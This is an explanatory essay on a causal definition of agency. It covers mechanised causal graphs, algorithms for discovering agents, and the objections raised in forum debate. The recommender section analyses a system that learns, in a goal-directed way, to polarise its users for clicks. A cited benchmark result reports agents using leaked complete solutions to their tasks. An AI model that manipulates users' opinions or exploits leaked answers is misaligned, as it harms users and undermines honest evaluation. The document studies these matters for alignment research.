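An experimenter can intervene at either level. Picking the mouse up and putting it in the right square is an intervention on X. It happens after the mouse has settled on its decision rule, so the mouse cannot adapt to it. Sanding the floor and letting the mouse find out is an intervention on X̃, which the mouse can adapt to. If the mouse repeated the same trial many times, learning only from earlier trials, an intervention on a mechanism would change every trial, while an intervention on an ordinary variable would change a single trial after the learning had finished. Measuring a mechanism would therefore require observing a great many trials, and strictly speaking infinitely many. Real cases can be more mixed, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the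 framework to games in which each agent is aware of only some of the interventions.

Repetition also explains how a reward can affect the choice that leads to it. Suppose a program repeatedly picks one of several options, X, and receives a reward, U. Its policy in round two depends on what it picked and received in round one, and therefore on how rewards worked in that round. If we leave the round-one choice and reward out of the graph, a direct arrow runs from the round-one reward mechanism to the round-two policy. Kenton and colleagues then merge the two rounds' copies of each mechanism, which gives an arrow from the reward mechanism, Ũ, to the policy, X̃. By convention, observing a merged mechanism means observing its later copy, and intervening on it means setting both copies. The arrow from Ũ to X̃ represents ordinary learning from experience in this case, although it appears to run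 backwards in time.

### Terminal edges

The mouse changes its decision rule when the ice changes and also when the cheese moves, so both X̃ and Ũ have arrows to D̃. But the mouse presumably wants the cheese and cares about its own position only as a way to get it. To distinguish these two kinds of response, Kenton and colleagues cut variables off from their effects and check which responses remain.

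They make the cuts with structural mechanism interventions. An intervention that sets V's mechanism to ṽ is structural if V no longer depends on its direct causes, written Pa:

Pr(V | Pa, do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = Pr(V | do(Ṽ = ṽ)).

V can still be random. An experimenter could toss a coin to decide whether to put the mouse in the left or right square, regardless of which way it had set off. Because this is an intervention on a mechanism, the mouse learns about it and can adapt.

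An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ when structural interventions have cut off W's effects on the variables directly downstream of it;
- Ṽ does not respond to W̃ when structural interventions have cut off V's effects on the variables directly downstream of it.

The condition about W tests whether the system values W for its own sake. If W matters only because of what it leads to, cutting off its effects removes the reason to respond. The condition about V tests whether V adapts for the sake of its effects. Without it, many physical processes would qualify as agents. A lawn, for instance, responds to people's walking habits by becoming sparser where they walk, but it would respond in the same way if nothing further depended on the grass.

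### From experiments to a diagram

Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm finds the mechanised causal graph and labels its terminal edges. For each ordered pair of variables, it varies the first while holding all the others fixed, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if there is any change in the second's probabilities. The algorithm stops with an error if the result is not a proper mechanised graph, for example because an ordinary variable influences a mechanism. Otherwise it tests each arrow between mechanisms against the two conditions for a terminal edge.

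The mouse's world has six variables and so thirty ordered pairs. Forcing the mouse to set off left or right changes where it is likely to land, so there is an arrow from D to X. Its starting direction doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese when its position is held fixed, so there is no arrow from D to U.

The arrows into the decision rule follow from the mouse's chances of getting the cheese. With the original p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, going right gets the cheese with probability 0.70 and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, the probability for going right falls to 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30 and the probability for going left rises to 0.70. The mouse switches from right to left, so the algorithm draws an arrow from Ũ to D̃. If the experimenter instead keeps q at 0.9 and makes the floor so slippery that p = 0.25, the mouse should also set off to the left,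 because it will probably slip and end up on the right. The algorithm therefore draws an arrow from X̃ to D̃ as well.

Some changes in the cheese would not have revealed this. The advantage of going right over going left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which changes sign only when p or q crosses one half. Changing q from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the advantage from 0.40 to 0.10, and the mouse still goes right. If p is 0.5, the mouse's choice makes no difference to where it lands, so moving the cheese gives it no reason to switch. The algorithm therefore has to try every setting of the other variables before it can leave an arrow out. In a forum reply, Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow at roughly that rate, but each extra variable also multiplies the number of settings to try for each pair.

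The two arrows into D̃ still need labels. Nothing lies downstream of U, so the cheese has no effects to cut off, and the mouse's rule still responds to where the cheese is. Next, the experimenter cuts the mouse's choice off from its effects by letting a coin toss decide where the mouse ends up. The mouse now gets the cheese half the time whatever it does and wherever the cheese usually lies, so moving the cheese gives it no reason to change its rule. The arrow from Ũ meets both conditions, so it is terminal.

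The arrow from X̃ fails the condition that the agent must care about the variable for its own sake, because the mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese. The experimenter could cut position off from its effects by handing out cheese with probability 0.9 wherever the mouse ends up. Both choices would then be worth 0.9 for every value of p, and the mouse would stop responding to the ice.

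The second algorithm turns the labelled graph into an influence diagram. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leads out of its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges link them, either directly or through other decisions and utilities. In the mouse example, D is a decision, X is a chance variable and U is a utility, and there is one agent. A modeller would have drawn the same diagram by assumption. In a system where X causes Y, Y causes Z, and no mechanism responds to any other, the algorithm finds no agents.

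### Going back from the diagram

The third algorithm derives the mechanised graph from an influence diagram. It uses a test by Daphne Koller and Brian Milch to find which mechanisms each decision rule responds to. The test adds a hypothetical new influence on how a variable V works. If knowing about this influence could tell the agent more about the utility its decision can affect, even when the agent already knows the decision and everything it observes when making it, the algorithm draws an arrow from V's mechanism to the decision rule. It labels the arrow terminal if V is one of the agent's utilities and a path runs from the decision to V without passing through another of those utilities.

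In the version of the example where the mouse can smell the cheese before it moves, the mouse will go left more often if the cheese is usually on the left instead of the right, but its decision rule, which is to follow the smell, stays the same. The third algorithm therefore draws no arrow from the mechanism that places the cheese to the decision rule. The rule does change with the ice, because on a floor with p = 0.25 the mouse does best by heading away from the smell. It also changes with the mouse's goal, since a mouse that wanted to avoid cheese would follow a different rule. So the mouse is still an agent, but an experimenter who only moved the cheese around would not detect its agency from the decision rule.

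Kenton and colleagues prove that, under their theorem's assumptions, converting an influence diagram into a mechanised graph and back returns the original diagram. Converting a mechanised graph into an influence diagram and back returns the original graph only under a further condition, because a mechanised graph can hold more information than an influence diagram. For example, an influence diagram cannot show that one chance variable's mechanism responds to another's.

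### Two diagrams that needed checking

That lost information affects the recommender system that Everitt and colleagues redesigned to avoid polarising users. The system is rewarded for predicted clicks, and their influence diagram shows no instrumental control incentive on the user's influenced opinion.

According to Kenton and colleagues, whether the system influences the user in a goal-directed way depends on where its click predictions come from. In the invented example, a neutral post gets 0.4 clicks, and a polarising post gets 0.7 if the user's opinion shifts but only 0.3 if it does not. Suppose the designers train the predictor on records of past clicks, as is common. Those records come from users whose opinions had shifted by the time they clicked, so the predictor will predict 0.7 clicks for a polarising post and the system will show it. If users became immune to polarisation, a predictor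 retrained on new records would predict 0.3, and the system would switch to neutral posts. The system's policy therefore adapts to the way its posts change people, so by their account it influences the user in a goal-directed way.

In the mechanised graph, this appears as a path from the mechanism of influenced opinion, through the mechanism of predicted clicks, to the decision rule. Everitt and colleagues probably had another way of making the predictions in mind, but their diagram fits both. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust an incentive analysis based on an influence diagram only if no mechanism other than a decision rule responds to other mechanisms. Anyone who wants to use the theorems about incentives therefore has to ask how the designers built each part of the system, as well as which variables affect which.

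The other case is a common design in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. A critic estimates the reward for each available action, and an actor uses these estimates to choose an action. The action affects the state of the world, S, which determines the reward, R. Kenton and colleagues model the actor's utility as the critic's estimate for the chosen action, Y, and the critic's utility as −(R − Y)², which is highest when the estimate equals the reward.

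In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano told them that this design cast doubt on incentive analysis. It seems reasonable to draw the critic as the only agent, but then neither the state nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's estimates to its utility, so the analysis finds no instrumental control incentive on either. In any practical sense, though, the system is trying to influence both.

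The first two algorithms find two agents in this system. The critic's best estimates change if the way actions affect the world changes. The actor's best rule does not change while the critic's estimates are held fixed, because the actor just follows them. Each decision rule has a terminal edge from its own utility, and nothing links the two pairs, so the algorithm treats them as separate agents. This explains what was wrong with the one-agent diagram, but the incentive analysis still doesn't work, because the definition of an instrumental control incentive applies only to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues say that someone would need to develop a version for several agents. They also draw a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic and treats the system as one agent choosing actions for reward. The expected incentives on state and reward appear in that diagram. Both diagrams are accurate,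 so the number of agents depends on which variables the modeller includes.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

According to the correctness theorem, if the real system is a mechanised game that satisfies five assumptions, then the first algorithm followed by the second returns that game's diagram exactly, with the right arrows, decisions, utilities and agents. In plain words, the assumptions are:

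1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility. Paths from decisions to utilities join each agent's decisions and utilities into a single group, separate from every other agent's.
2. After any intervention on the mechanisms, every agent maximises expected utility in every situation it could face, including situations that its own policy would avoid.
3. If several decision rules are equally good, an agent chooses between them by a fixed order of preference, so it never switches without a reason.
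4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal edges leading into them.
5. Experimenters can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way they like.

The proof that the algorithm finds every decision starts from the first assumption, which guarantees a path from each decision to one of the agent's utilities. The fifth assumption lets an experimenter make every variable along this path copy the one before it, so that the utility is 1 if the agent chooses 1 and 0 if it chooses 0. An optimal agent chooses 1. If the experimenter then reverses the last step, so that choosing 0 gives a utility of 1, the agent switches to 0, which shows that its rule responds to the utility's mechanism. If the experimenter cuts the decision off from all its effects, every rule becomes equally good. The third assumption then implies that the agent stops responding, so both conditions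 for a terminal edge hold.

A similar argument shows that the algorithm never labels a non-utility variable as a utility. Once an experimenter has cut a non-utility variable off from its effects, changing that variable's mechanism cannot change any agent's expected utility, so an optimal agent has no reason to respond.

The claim that the algorithm marks only decisions as decisions follows almost directly from the fourth assumption. The algorithm marks a variable as a decision when a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and the assumption says that only decisions have such edges. Kenton and colleagues present this as a weak form of the usual assumption that mechanisms are independent, which is reasonable for things like rocks and weather. But the theorem cannot settle a dispute over whether a particular adaptive system is an agent, because that dispute is about whether the fourth assumption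 holds.

The 2022 paper also relies heavily on the assumption of optimal play. The agent must find the best policy after every intervention, however strange, and not merely improve when its circumstances change. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues accordingly state this condition in *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later forum post that shares three authors with the 2022 paper. They say that the criteria for decisions and utilities are necessary and sufficient if the agents are "ideal game-theoretic players".

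Small departures from the third assumption can change the algorithm's result. Suppose a mouse habitually heads towards the usual location of the cheese, even when a coin toss decides where the mouse ends up. The habit does it no harm, because its choice no longer makes a difference. But its decision rule still responds to the cheese after the experimenter has cut off the effects of its choice, so the arrow from Ũ fails the second condition for a terminal edge. The algorithm then removes the label and identifies no agent. The third assumption rules such habits out, but real animals and trained programs may well have them. An experimenter would presumably want to ignore small or pointless responses, but the algorithm has no threshold for excluding them.

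Kenton and colleagues also list weaker conditions under which the algorithm will find a given decision, though it may then mistake other variables for decisions and so identify agents where there are none. The model must include the utility or some variable on the way to it. That variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour, and there must be interventions that change the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. These conditions are easier to meet in practice.

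Kenton and colleagues think the first of the five assumptions is the most likely to exclude interesting cases, and they give two examples. One is an assistance game, in which a human who knows their own preferences acts alongside a robot that can only infer them from what the human does. The human and the robot have the same utility, which links all their decisions together, so the algorithm assigns those decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is correct here but the rule for grouping decisions into agents needs improvement.

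In the other case, two agents affect each other's utility, but one agent's decision cannot affect its own utility. The algorithm marks that agent's decision and utility as chance variables, so the agent disappears from the diagram. For example, a shop can treat its customers well or badly, and a customer decides whether to buy before finding out how this visit will go. Good service on the day doesn't change what the shop earns from that sale, but a known policy of good service may bring people in. The shop's decision rule can then affect its utility through the customers' decision rule. The second and third assumptions exclude agents that influence their utility this way, and Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to do so.

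The fifth assumption is the hardest to satisfy outside a computer. A programmer can easily make a simulated mouse land on the left whenever it chooses to go right, but nobody can change an economy in that way and make sure that everyone in it knows. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied to similar criticism on the forum that the main value is in having an experiment that someone could run in principle, because it helps people think clearly about agents even if nobody runs it.

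All five assumptions presuppose that the modeller has already chosen the variables and said how to measure and change each of them, including the mechanisms. The 2022 abstract says that the algorithm discovers agents "from empirical data". *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the abstract for the journal version, adds the qualification "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The choice of variables matters because the same thing can count as a decision in one model and as a utility in another.

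The theorem assumes that the system is a game, with agents, decisions and utilities, and shows that an experimenter who cannot see these labels can recover them. The labels therefore make a difference to behaviour, so two people who draw different diagrams of the same game, with the same variables, can in principle find out who is right. The theorem gives no such guarantee for a system that may not be a game, such as an ant colony or a large language model. For those systems, the algorithm's output is what the definition counts as an agent, and whether to accept it depends on whether the definition is good.

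### Comparison with Garrabrant, Ngo and Flint

Kenton and colleagues say that their definition closely matches Garrabrant's definition of an agent as a way for the future to affect the past. In the mouse's graph, the ordinary arrows run forward from choice to position to cheese, and the arrows into the decision rule run back from the mechanisms of position and cheese. When the agent learns by repetition, the influence on its policy comes from earlier rounds, not from the future.

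MacDermott and colleagues suggest reading mechanised graphs in the spirit of Garrabrant's plan to put coarse descriptions before detailed ones, and they link this reading to finite factored sets, the framework he introduced at MIRI just after *Saving Time*. On this reading, a mechanism variable is a coarser description than the ordinary variable it governs. For example, where the cheese usually lies is coarser than where it lies today, and the arrow runs from the coarse variable to the detailed one, as in Garrabrant's plan. But an observer can only learn where the cheese usually lies from many trials, which suggests an arrow in the opposite direction. Kenton and colleagues deal with this by specifying what it means to observe a mechanism and to intervene on one. That is enough for their purposes, but it does not give Pearl's graphs the general way to handle abstraction that Garrabrant thought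 they lacked.

Ngo's list of six properties, which includes self-awareness and planning, is much more demanding. The mouse could pass every experiment by trial and error, without any idea that it is part of the world and without comparing plans. Kenton and colleagues recommend their weaker notion as a test of one aspect of goal-directedness, whether a system influences a variable in a directed way or only incidentally. If a system would act the same whether or not its actions affected people's opinions, then it is not trying to change those opinions, even if it changes them a lot. The test gives a definite result where two readers of Ngo's list could disagree. It does not show whether a system has the large-scale, long-term goals that Ngo was worried about, since a mouse that wants cheese and a machine that wants to run the world would both pass.

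Kenton and colleagues found that Flint's definition could not locate the agent within a system, which their algorithm does by picking out a decision variable. The two definitions differ more than Kenton and colleagues' remarks suggest, because they also use different tests. Flint disturbs the state of a running system and asks whether it still reaches the same target, while Kenton and colleagues change how actions lead to outcomes and ask whether the policy changes.

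Flint counts his program for finding the square root of two as an optimising system, but it fails Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent. One line of the program in *The ground of optimization* states the function to minimise, (x² − 2)², and another gives a formula for its slope. Only the slope formula guides the search, so if someone changes the first line to (x² − 3)², the program still finds the square root of two. If its output is the candidate decision and the function's value is the candidate utility, the program fails the test in the same way as the rock. A version that calculated the slope from whatever function it was given would pass. So would the original program together with its author, who would have written a different slope formula for a different function. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of a thermostat and its designers.

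## Hard cases for the causal definition of an agent

### Thermostats, reflexes and frozen policies

Suppose someone alters a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. Under the 2022 definition, the thermostat is not an agent, because its rule stays the same when the effects of its actions change. But if the designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built the thermostat to switch it on when the room was warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

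Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. After training, engineers often freeze the policy, which means they stop updating its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns observations into actions. A frozen policy will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects, although retraining under the new conditions would have produced a different policy. So under the causal definition, the training process is an agent, but the learned policy generally is not. The researchers accept that this may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

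In a comment on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov objected that most readers think of an agent as a physical thing. A thermostat plus the history of its design is an odd object. A learned policy is either an abstract description of behaviour or a file that stores the description, and few people would call either an agent. He would have preferred a less loaded word, such as "consequentialist".

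Ryan Carey, who had helped write the theory of incentives, asked in another comment whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt replied that people would have evolved different reflexes in a different sort of world, so he treated the reflex as evolution's decision. He compared it to a thermostat, which gets its agency from its designers. This is consistent, but it makes the definition very broad. A liver and the bark of a tree would also be different in a different world, so each belongs to an agent if evolution counts as part of the system. In practice, whether a rule counts as a policy depends on how long an experimenter waits, after changing the world, before checking whether the rule has changed. A person may adapt within seconds, while retraining takes longer and a reflex takes many generations to change.

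A training process and the policy it produces can pursue different things, so it matters which one the definition is applied to. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran to the far right wherever the coin was. If the coins in training had always been on the left instead of the right, training would presumably have produced an agent that ran left. Under the definition, the whole training process is therefore an agent that pursues the coin, but the trained policy alone is not an agent. Neither result helps much in predicting that the deployed system will run right.

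Everitt said he wanted to think further about what he called "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and do not merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. He thought an ant probably would not quite qualify, but a human would, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He described these thoughts as half-developed.

### Language-model agents that can read about a change

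A language-model agent works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. Its weights usually stay fixed while it works, like those of a frozen policy, but you can tell it in plain English that the world has changed. Kenton and colleagues note that this is also the easy way to inform a person.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested seven language models on tasks in a computer terminal. For each task, they took a solution that worked, identified a condition it relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder, and changed the environment to remove that condition. The goal stayed the same and the task remained solvable. On one of three sets of tasks, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4% when the agents had to discover the change for themselves. Telling them what had changed, but not how to respond, recovered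 71.7% of the loss on average, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across models.

Singh and colleagues do not discuss the 2022 definition, and whether their language-model agents meet it depends on what counts as the policy. If the policy is the model's entire mapping from text to commands, then the sentence about the folder is one more input, the policy never changes, and the model is no more an agent than the thermostat is. If the policy is the rule the model follows within a task after reading the instructions, then it does change when the model learns that its actions have different effects. The second reading seems better, because Kenton and colleagues require that the agent be able to find out about an intervention on a mechanism, and people find out about most changes by hearing or reading about them. On this reading, a language-model agent adapts without retraining, which is what Everitt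 wanted from a proper agent.

Even a proper agent may get its ability to adapt from training, as humans got theirs from evolution. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary tasks, and it then solved 11.1% of the altered ones. When they replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions of the same tasks, it solved 27.6%, and its success on ordinary tasks barely changed. A proper agent differs from other systems in that it can change course without further training.

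These agents also adapt unreliably. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a benchmark in which the environment changes partway through, agents gave identical assessments before and after the change in 36.3% of eligible episodes. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on one benchmark came across complete solutions to their tasks in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50%. The last result is weaker evidence of a failure to adapt, since a model may avoid a leaked answer because using it looks like cheating.

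A system that adapts only partially can still count as an agent. The correctness theorem assumes optimal play, but the definition requires only that the policy would change. The algorithm poses a bigger difficulty, because it counts a response as a decision only if the response disappears once the decision has no effects. A language model's output can vary with irrelevant changes to its prompt, so its commands might well vary with what the task rewarded even if an experimenter had told it that they would do nothing. The algorithm would then remove the decision label, as it does for a mouse that heads for the cheese out of habit, and could find no agent in a system that many people would call one.

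### A thermometer in three frames

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on the frame, meaning the choice of which variables to include. Their example has three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer that someone builds from it, and whether the thermometer gives a correct reading. The blueprint affects the thermometer, which affects the reading. Three modellers who include different variables get different results from the algorithm:

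| Variables included | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | decision | chance | utility |
| Thermometer and reading | not included | decision | utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | decision | utility | not included |

The modeller who includes all three variables finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop read blueprints by another convention, or if people measured temperature on another scale. For the modeller who leaves out the blueprint, a new scale leads to a different thermometer, so the thermometer looks like the decision. These findings are compatible because the thermometer's mechanism differs between the two models. In the larger model it is the way the workshop turns a blueprint into an instrument, while in the smaller one it is the probability of each kind of thermometer, which depends on the designer's unmodelled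 work. The third modeller leaves out the thermometer's purpose, so the designer seems to want the thermometer for its own sake.

The last of these results is awkward for alignment theory, which relies heavily on the difference between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. A modeller who leaves out what a system uses money for will conclude that it wants money for its own sake. Experiments will confirm that conclusion, and it will be correct for the variables the modeller chose.

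Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, draw a much more general conclusion. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Each of the four properties, they argue, depends on a choice that the system itself does not settle:

- Boundary: when someone uses a stick to feel their way, one can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
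- Source of action: whether a causal model contains an agent depends on the choice of variables, a point that Abel and colleagues take from the 2022 paper.
- Goal: a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, so one needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- Adaptation: a fixed policy that picks an action for each situation is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the policy counts.

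The 2022 definition stipulates that only a change of policy counts as adaptation, and that the algorithm identifies the goal from the terminal edges (the links showing that a decision rule responds to a variable for its own sake). It leaves the boundary and the choice of variables to the modeller.

Abel and colleagues say that in some cases one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another shows none. The thermometer is not such a case, since all three frames contain an agent and differ only in how they label the variables. Kenton, replying to a question on the forum, expected this to hold more widely. He thought that a model with an agent should still contain at least one after a modeller merges variables, though the number of agents and the labels may change. He had no results to support this.

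Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) have since proved in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that, under certain conditions, no faithful coarser description can turn a group of variables whose mechanisms never respond to anything into an agent that does respond. But a coarser description can easily remove an agent. A model that includes the blueprint but nothing it affects contains no agent, because nothing in the model could be a reason for drawing one blueprint over another. The thermostat is probably the best case for Abel and colleagues, because it is reasonable to model it with or without its designers.

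Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is harder to accept. A car's speed depends on a frame of reference too, but people who agree on a frame agree on the speed, and they can convert between frames. Someone with the three-variable model of the thermometer can work out what the other two modellers will find, but neither of them can do the reverse, which is a reason to prefer the larger model. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose between frames by how well they predict or explain, but leave open which principle is best.

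### The actor and the critic

Christiano's objection concerned a diagram in which the critic is the only agent and the actor follows its estimates. That diagram shows no instrumental control incentive on the reward, although the system as a whole seems to influence the reward.

The diagram goes wrong when it treats either the actor or the critic as mere machinery, because it then misses the connection between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going left leads to a good state with probability 0.2 and going right leads there with probability 0.8. The reward comes with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. An accurate critic values going left at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 and going right at 0.74, so the actor goes right. If the effects of the two actions are swapped, the actor keeps going right until the critic learns the new effects. The critic's estimates then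 swap too, and the actor goes left. The actor therefore responds to changes in the world only through the critic, which never acts on the world directly.

The algorithm's two-agent diagram avoids the mistake, but the incentive is still undefined for diagrams with several agents. Kenton and colleagues say only that a definition would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and the critic. Their coarser, single-agent diagram gives the expected answer, but Jørgensen and colleagues complain that Kenton and colleagues never justified it, so they supply an argument themselves.

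The coarse model passes their test if it predicts the same results as the detailed one after every intervention that has a counterpart in both. In the detailed model, the critic's best estimate for each action is that action's expected reward, and the actor picks the action with the higher estimate. A single agent maximising reward would make the same choice, whatever the four probabilities are, so the coarse model passes and the single-agent definition applies. With the numbers above, the system expects a reward of 0.74. This would fall to 0.26 if the state were as it would have been had the actor gone left. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the state, as Christiano thought it should.

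The coarse model has no variable for the critic, so it cannot describe a system whose critic has gone wrong. If someone froze the critic's estimates and then swapped the two actions, the actor would keep going right and get an expected reward of 0.26. According to the single-agent diagram, it would go left. The proof also assumes that the critic's estimates are exact, but a real critic's estimates are only approximate. Jørgensen and colleagues say that their framework can accommodate approximate rationality, but they do not work this out for the actor and critic.

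Leventov had proposed a similar model in his forum comment. He treated the version of the algorithm in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook as a single agent that chooses the action, with the critic's estimates as part of the mechanism behind the choice. The proof shows when this is a fair simplification.

### A recommender trained on its own users

Everitt and colleagues redesigned the recommender to be rewarded for predicted clicks, but it still adapts to how its posts change people if the predictor learns from past clicks. Kenton and colleagues say this "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis" and on its applications. If the same graph supports opposite conclusions under different readings, nobody can safely draw either one from the graph alone. Everitt co-wrote both the 2021 analysis and the 2022 paper, and several of the applications listed as doubtful are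 also his.

Kenton and colleagues say that their condition for trusting the analysis (only decision rules may respond to other mechanisms) is often reasonable, since researchers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent. But they also argue that this assumption fails in systems that contain agents, and give sociological data and reinforcement learning data as likely examples. A recommender that learns from its users' behaviour involves both. To check the condition, an engineer would have to ask, for each component that learns from data, whether the data would have been different if another part of the system had worked differently. A model that scores a chatbot's answers would probably fail this check if it had learned from the ratings of people whose standards the chatbot had influenced.

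The recommender resembles the actor and critic more closely than the 2022 paper suggests. If a modeller adds the predictor's error to the diagram, the predictor becomes an agent that tries to make accurate estimates, like the critic, and the recommender becomes an agent that follows them, like the actor. The predictor's mechanism is now a decision rule, so its response to users no longer breaks the condition. But the definition of the incentive does not cover two agents. Merging them, as Jørgensen and colleagues merge the actor and critic, produces a single agent that is rewarded for real clicks, which is the system the redesign was supposed to replace. In the earlier example, this agent shows the polarising post and gets 0.7 clicks instead of 0.4. Jørgensen and colleagues do not discuss recommenders, so this extends their argument, and it assumes that the predictor is accurate.

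None of this applies if the predictions have another source. Leventov pointed out that a designer could use a fixed formula to convert the strength of a user's preference into a number of clicks. The formula would stay the same however users reacted to posts, so the original analysis would stand.

### Two agents with one utility

In an assistance game, only the person knows their preferences, but the robot shares their utility, so the algorithm merges the two into one agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest a possible fix, which is to check whether decision rules depend on one another in a loop. Someone who remembers their past moves can settle the rule for the last move first and then work backwards, so there is no loop. The person's and robot's rules do form a loop, because the best way to signal a preference depends on how the robot reads signals, and the best way to read them depends on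 how the person sends them. Such a loop could mark the boundary between two agents, but Kenton and colleagues leave the idea for future work.

An example by Jørgensen and colleagues shows why the merger is wrong. Two players each choose 0 or 1. Both get 1 if they both choose 0, both get 2 if they both choose 1, and otherwise they get nothing. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent making both choices would pick 1 and 1, so the pair does not behave like one agent, even though both players want the same thing. If each player instead assumed that the other would respond to its choice in the best way, both would always choose 1, and describing them as one agent would be accurate.

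In an assistance game, the person and the robot could likewise settle into a poor convention in which each does its best given what the other does. The merged diagram cannot represent this, because a single agent would choose the best pair of rules. It leaves out misunderstandings between the two partners, which are one of the main things a designer would want to examine.

A group does not need a shared utility to act as one agent either. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, all with different preferences about pollution, and tested whether treating each country as a single agent would predict its choices. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and compared the predictions with a baseline that ignored the change. Treating countries as agents cut the error by 95.0% under a voting system with payments that make honest voting each citizen's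 best strategy, and by 88.6% when the median voter decided. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the predictions were 9.3% worse than the baseline. So whether a group acts as one agent depends on how its members' choices are combined, and can be a matter of degree.

### The forum exchange with Carey and Leventov

Carey granted that the definition works well once somebody has divided the variables into mechanisms and ordinary variables, and one can then look for a path from the utility's mechanism to the decision rule. But in a physical system, someone first has to decide what counts as the policy, and which of the things that shape the policy count as representing the effects of the system's actions. Carey raised the second question because an action cannot influence the earlier rule that produced it. At most, something inside an ant represents the coming battle, and he asked how accurate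 this representation has to be before it counts. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition did more to clarify how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to do it.

Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on the division between ordinary variables and mechanisms. He said the paper should perhaps have put more emphasis on its appendix on repeated choices, where the repetition provides this division. The option chosen and the reward vary from round to round, so they are ordinary variables, while the policy behind the choice and the odds behind the reward are mechanisms.

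This works when there are rounds and the policy stays fixed within each one. Leventov thought this a dangerous assumption to make about agents that can reflect. A single event may completely change how a person makes a certain decision, and others may anticipate this. An ordinary variable would then influence a mechanism, which the formalism forbids, and the discovery algorithm would stop with an error. Language-model agents raise the same problem. Suppose one discovers halfway through a task that a folder is locked and tries another approach. It may have changed its policy because of what it observed, or followed a single policy that covers locked folders, and the definition doesn't determine which.

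*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 paper, presents a version of the mouse example without separate mechanism variables. The algorithm finds an agent in the original but not in this version, although the two are essentially the same causal model. This supports Carey, because the result depends on how the modeller labelled the variables, and many physical systems can sensibly be labelled in more than one way.

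Leventov's other main objection was that a mechanism is "purely a product of the modeller's imagination" if nobody can intervene on it and the only evidence about it comes from the ordinary variable it is supposed to govern. In the mouse example, he would treat the mechanisms as beliefs in the mouse's brain and draw the arrows from the ordinary variables to the mechanisms, since the mouse learns about the ice by slipping on it.

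The objection is weak for the ice, because an experimenter can sand the floor. It is stronger for the way posts change people's opinions, which nobody can set at will. Leventov was also right that beliefs matter. Kenton and colleagues have to assume that the mouse knows about each change, so their experiments alter the floor and the mouse's beliefs together. The two are easy to separate with a language-model agent, because an experimenter can tell it that a folder is locked when it is not. If the agent believes this and changes its plan, its policy has responded to a change in belief alone. An experimenter who wants to know whether the system is an agent might learn as much from the false statement as from locking the folder.

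He added that the paper itself does not keep the two kinds of variable apart, because it treats the recommender's model of its user as an ordinary variable when he thought it was clearly a mechanism. The paper also corrects an earlier diagram of systems whose actions humans can override, in which a decision rule appeared as an ordinary variable. If specialists have trouble telling the two kinds apart in their own diagrams, outsiders are likely to have more trouble.

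Everitt's point that the experiments need only be possible in principle came from an exchange about how hard the algorithm would be to run. He had first told a reader that "whether there are practical causal inference algorithms or not is almost irrelevant." Someone objected that the paper repeatedly refers to causal experiments, empirical data and real systems. Everitt conceded that he had put it slightly too strongly, but said an algorithm to list all the agents in an environment was not possible, at least not yet. He thought influence diagrams were mainly useful for making informal arguments precise, because using them requires people to state their assumptions.

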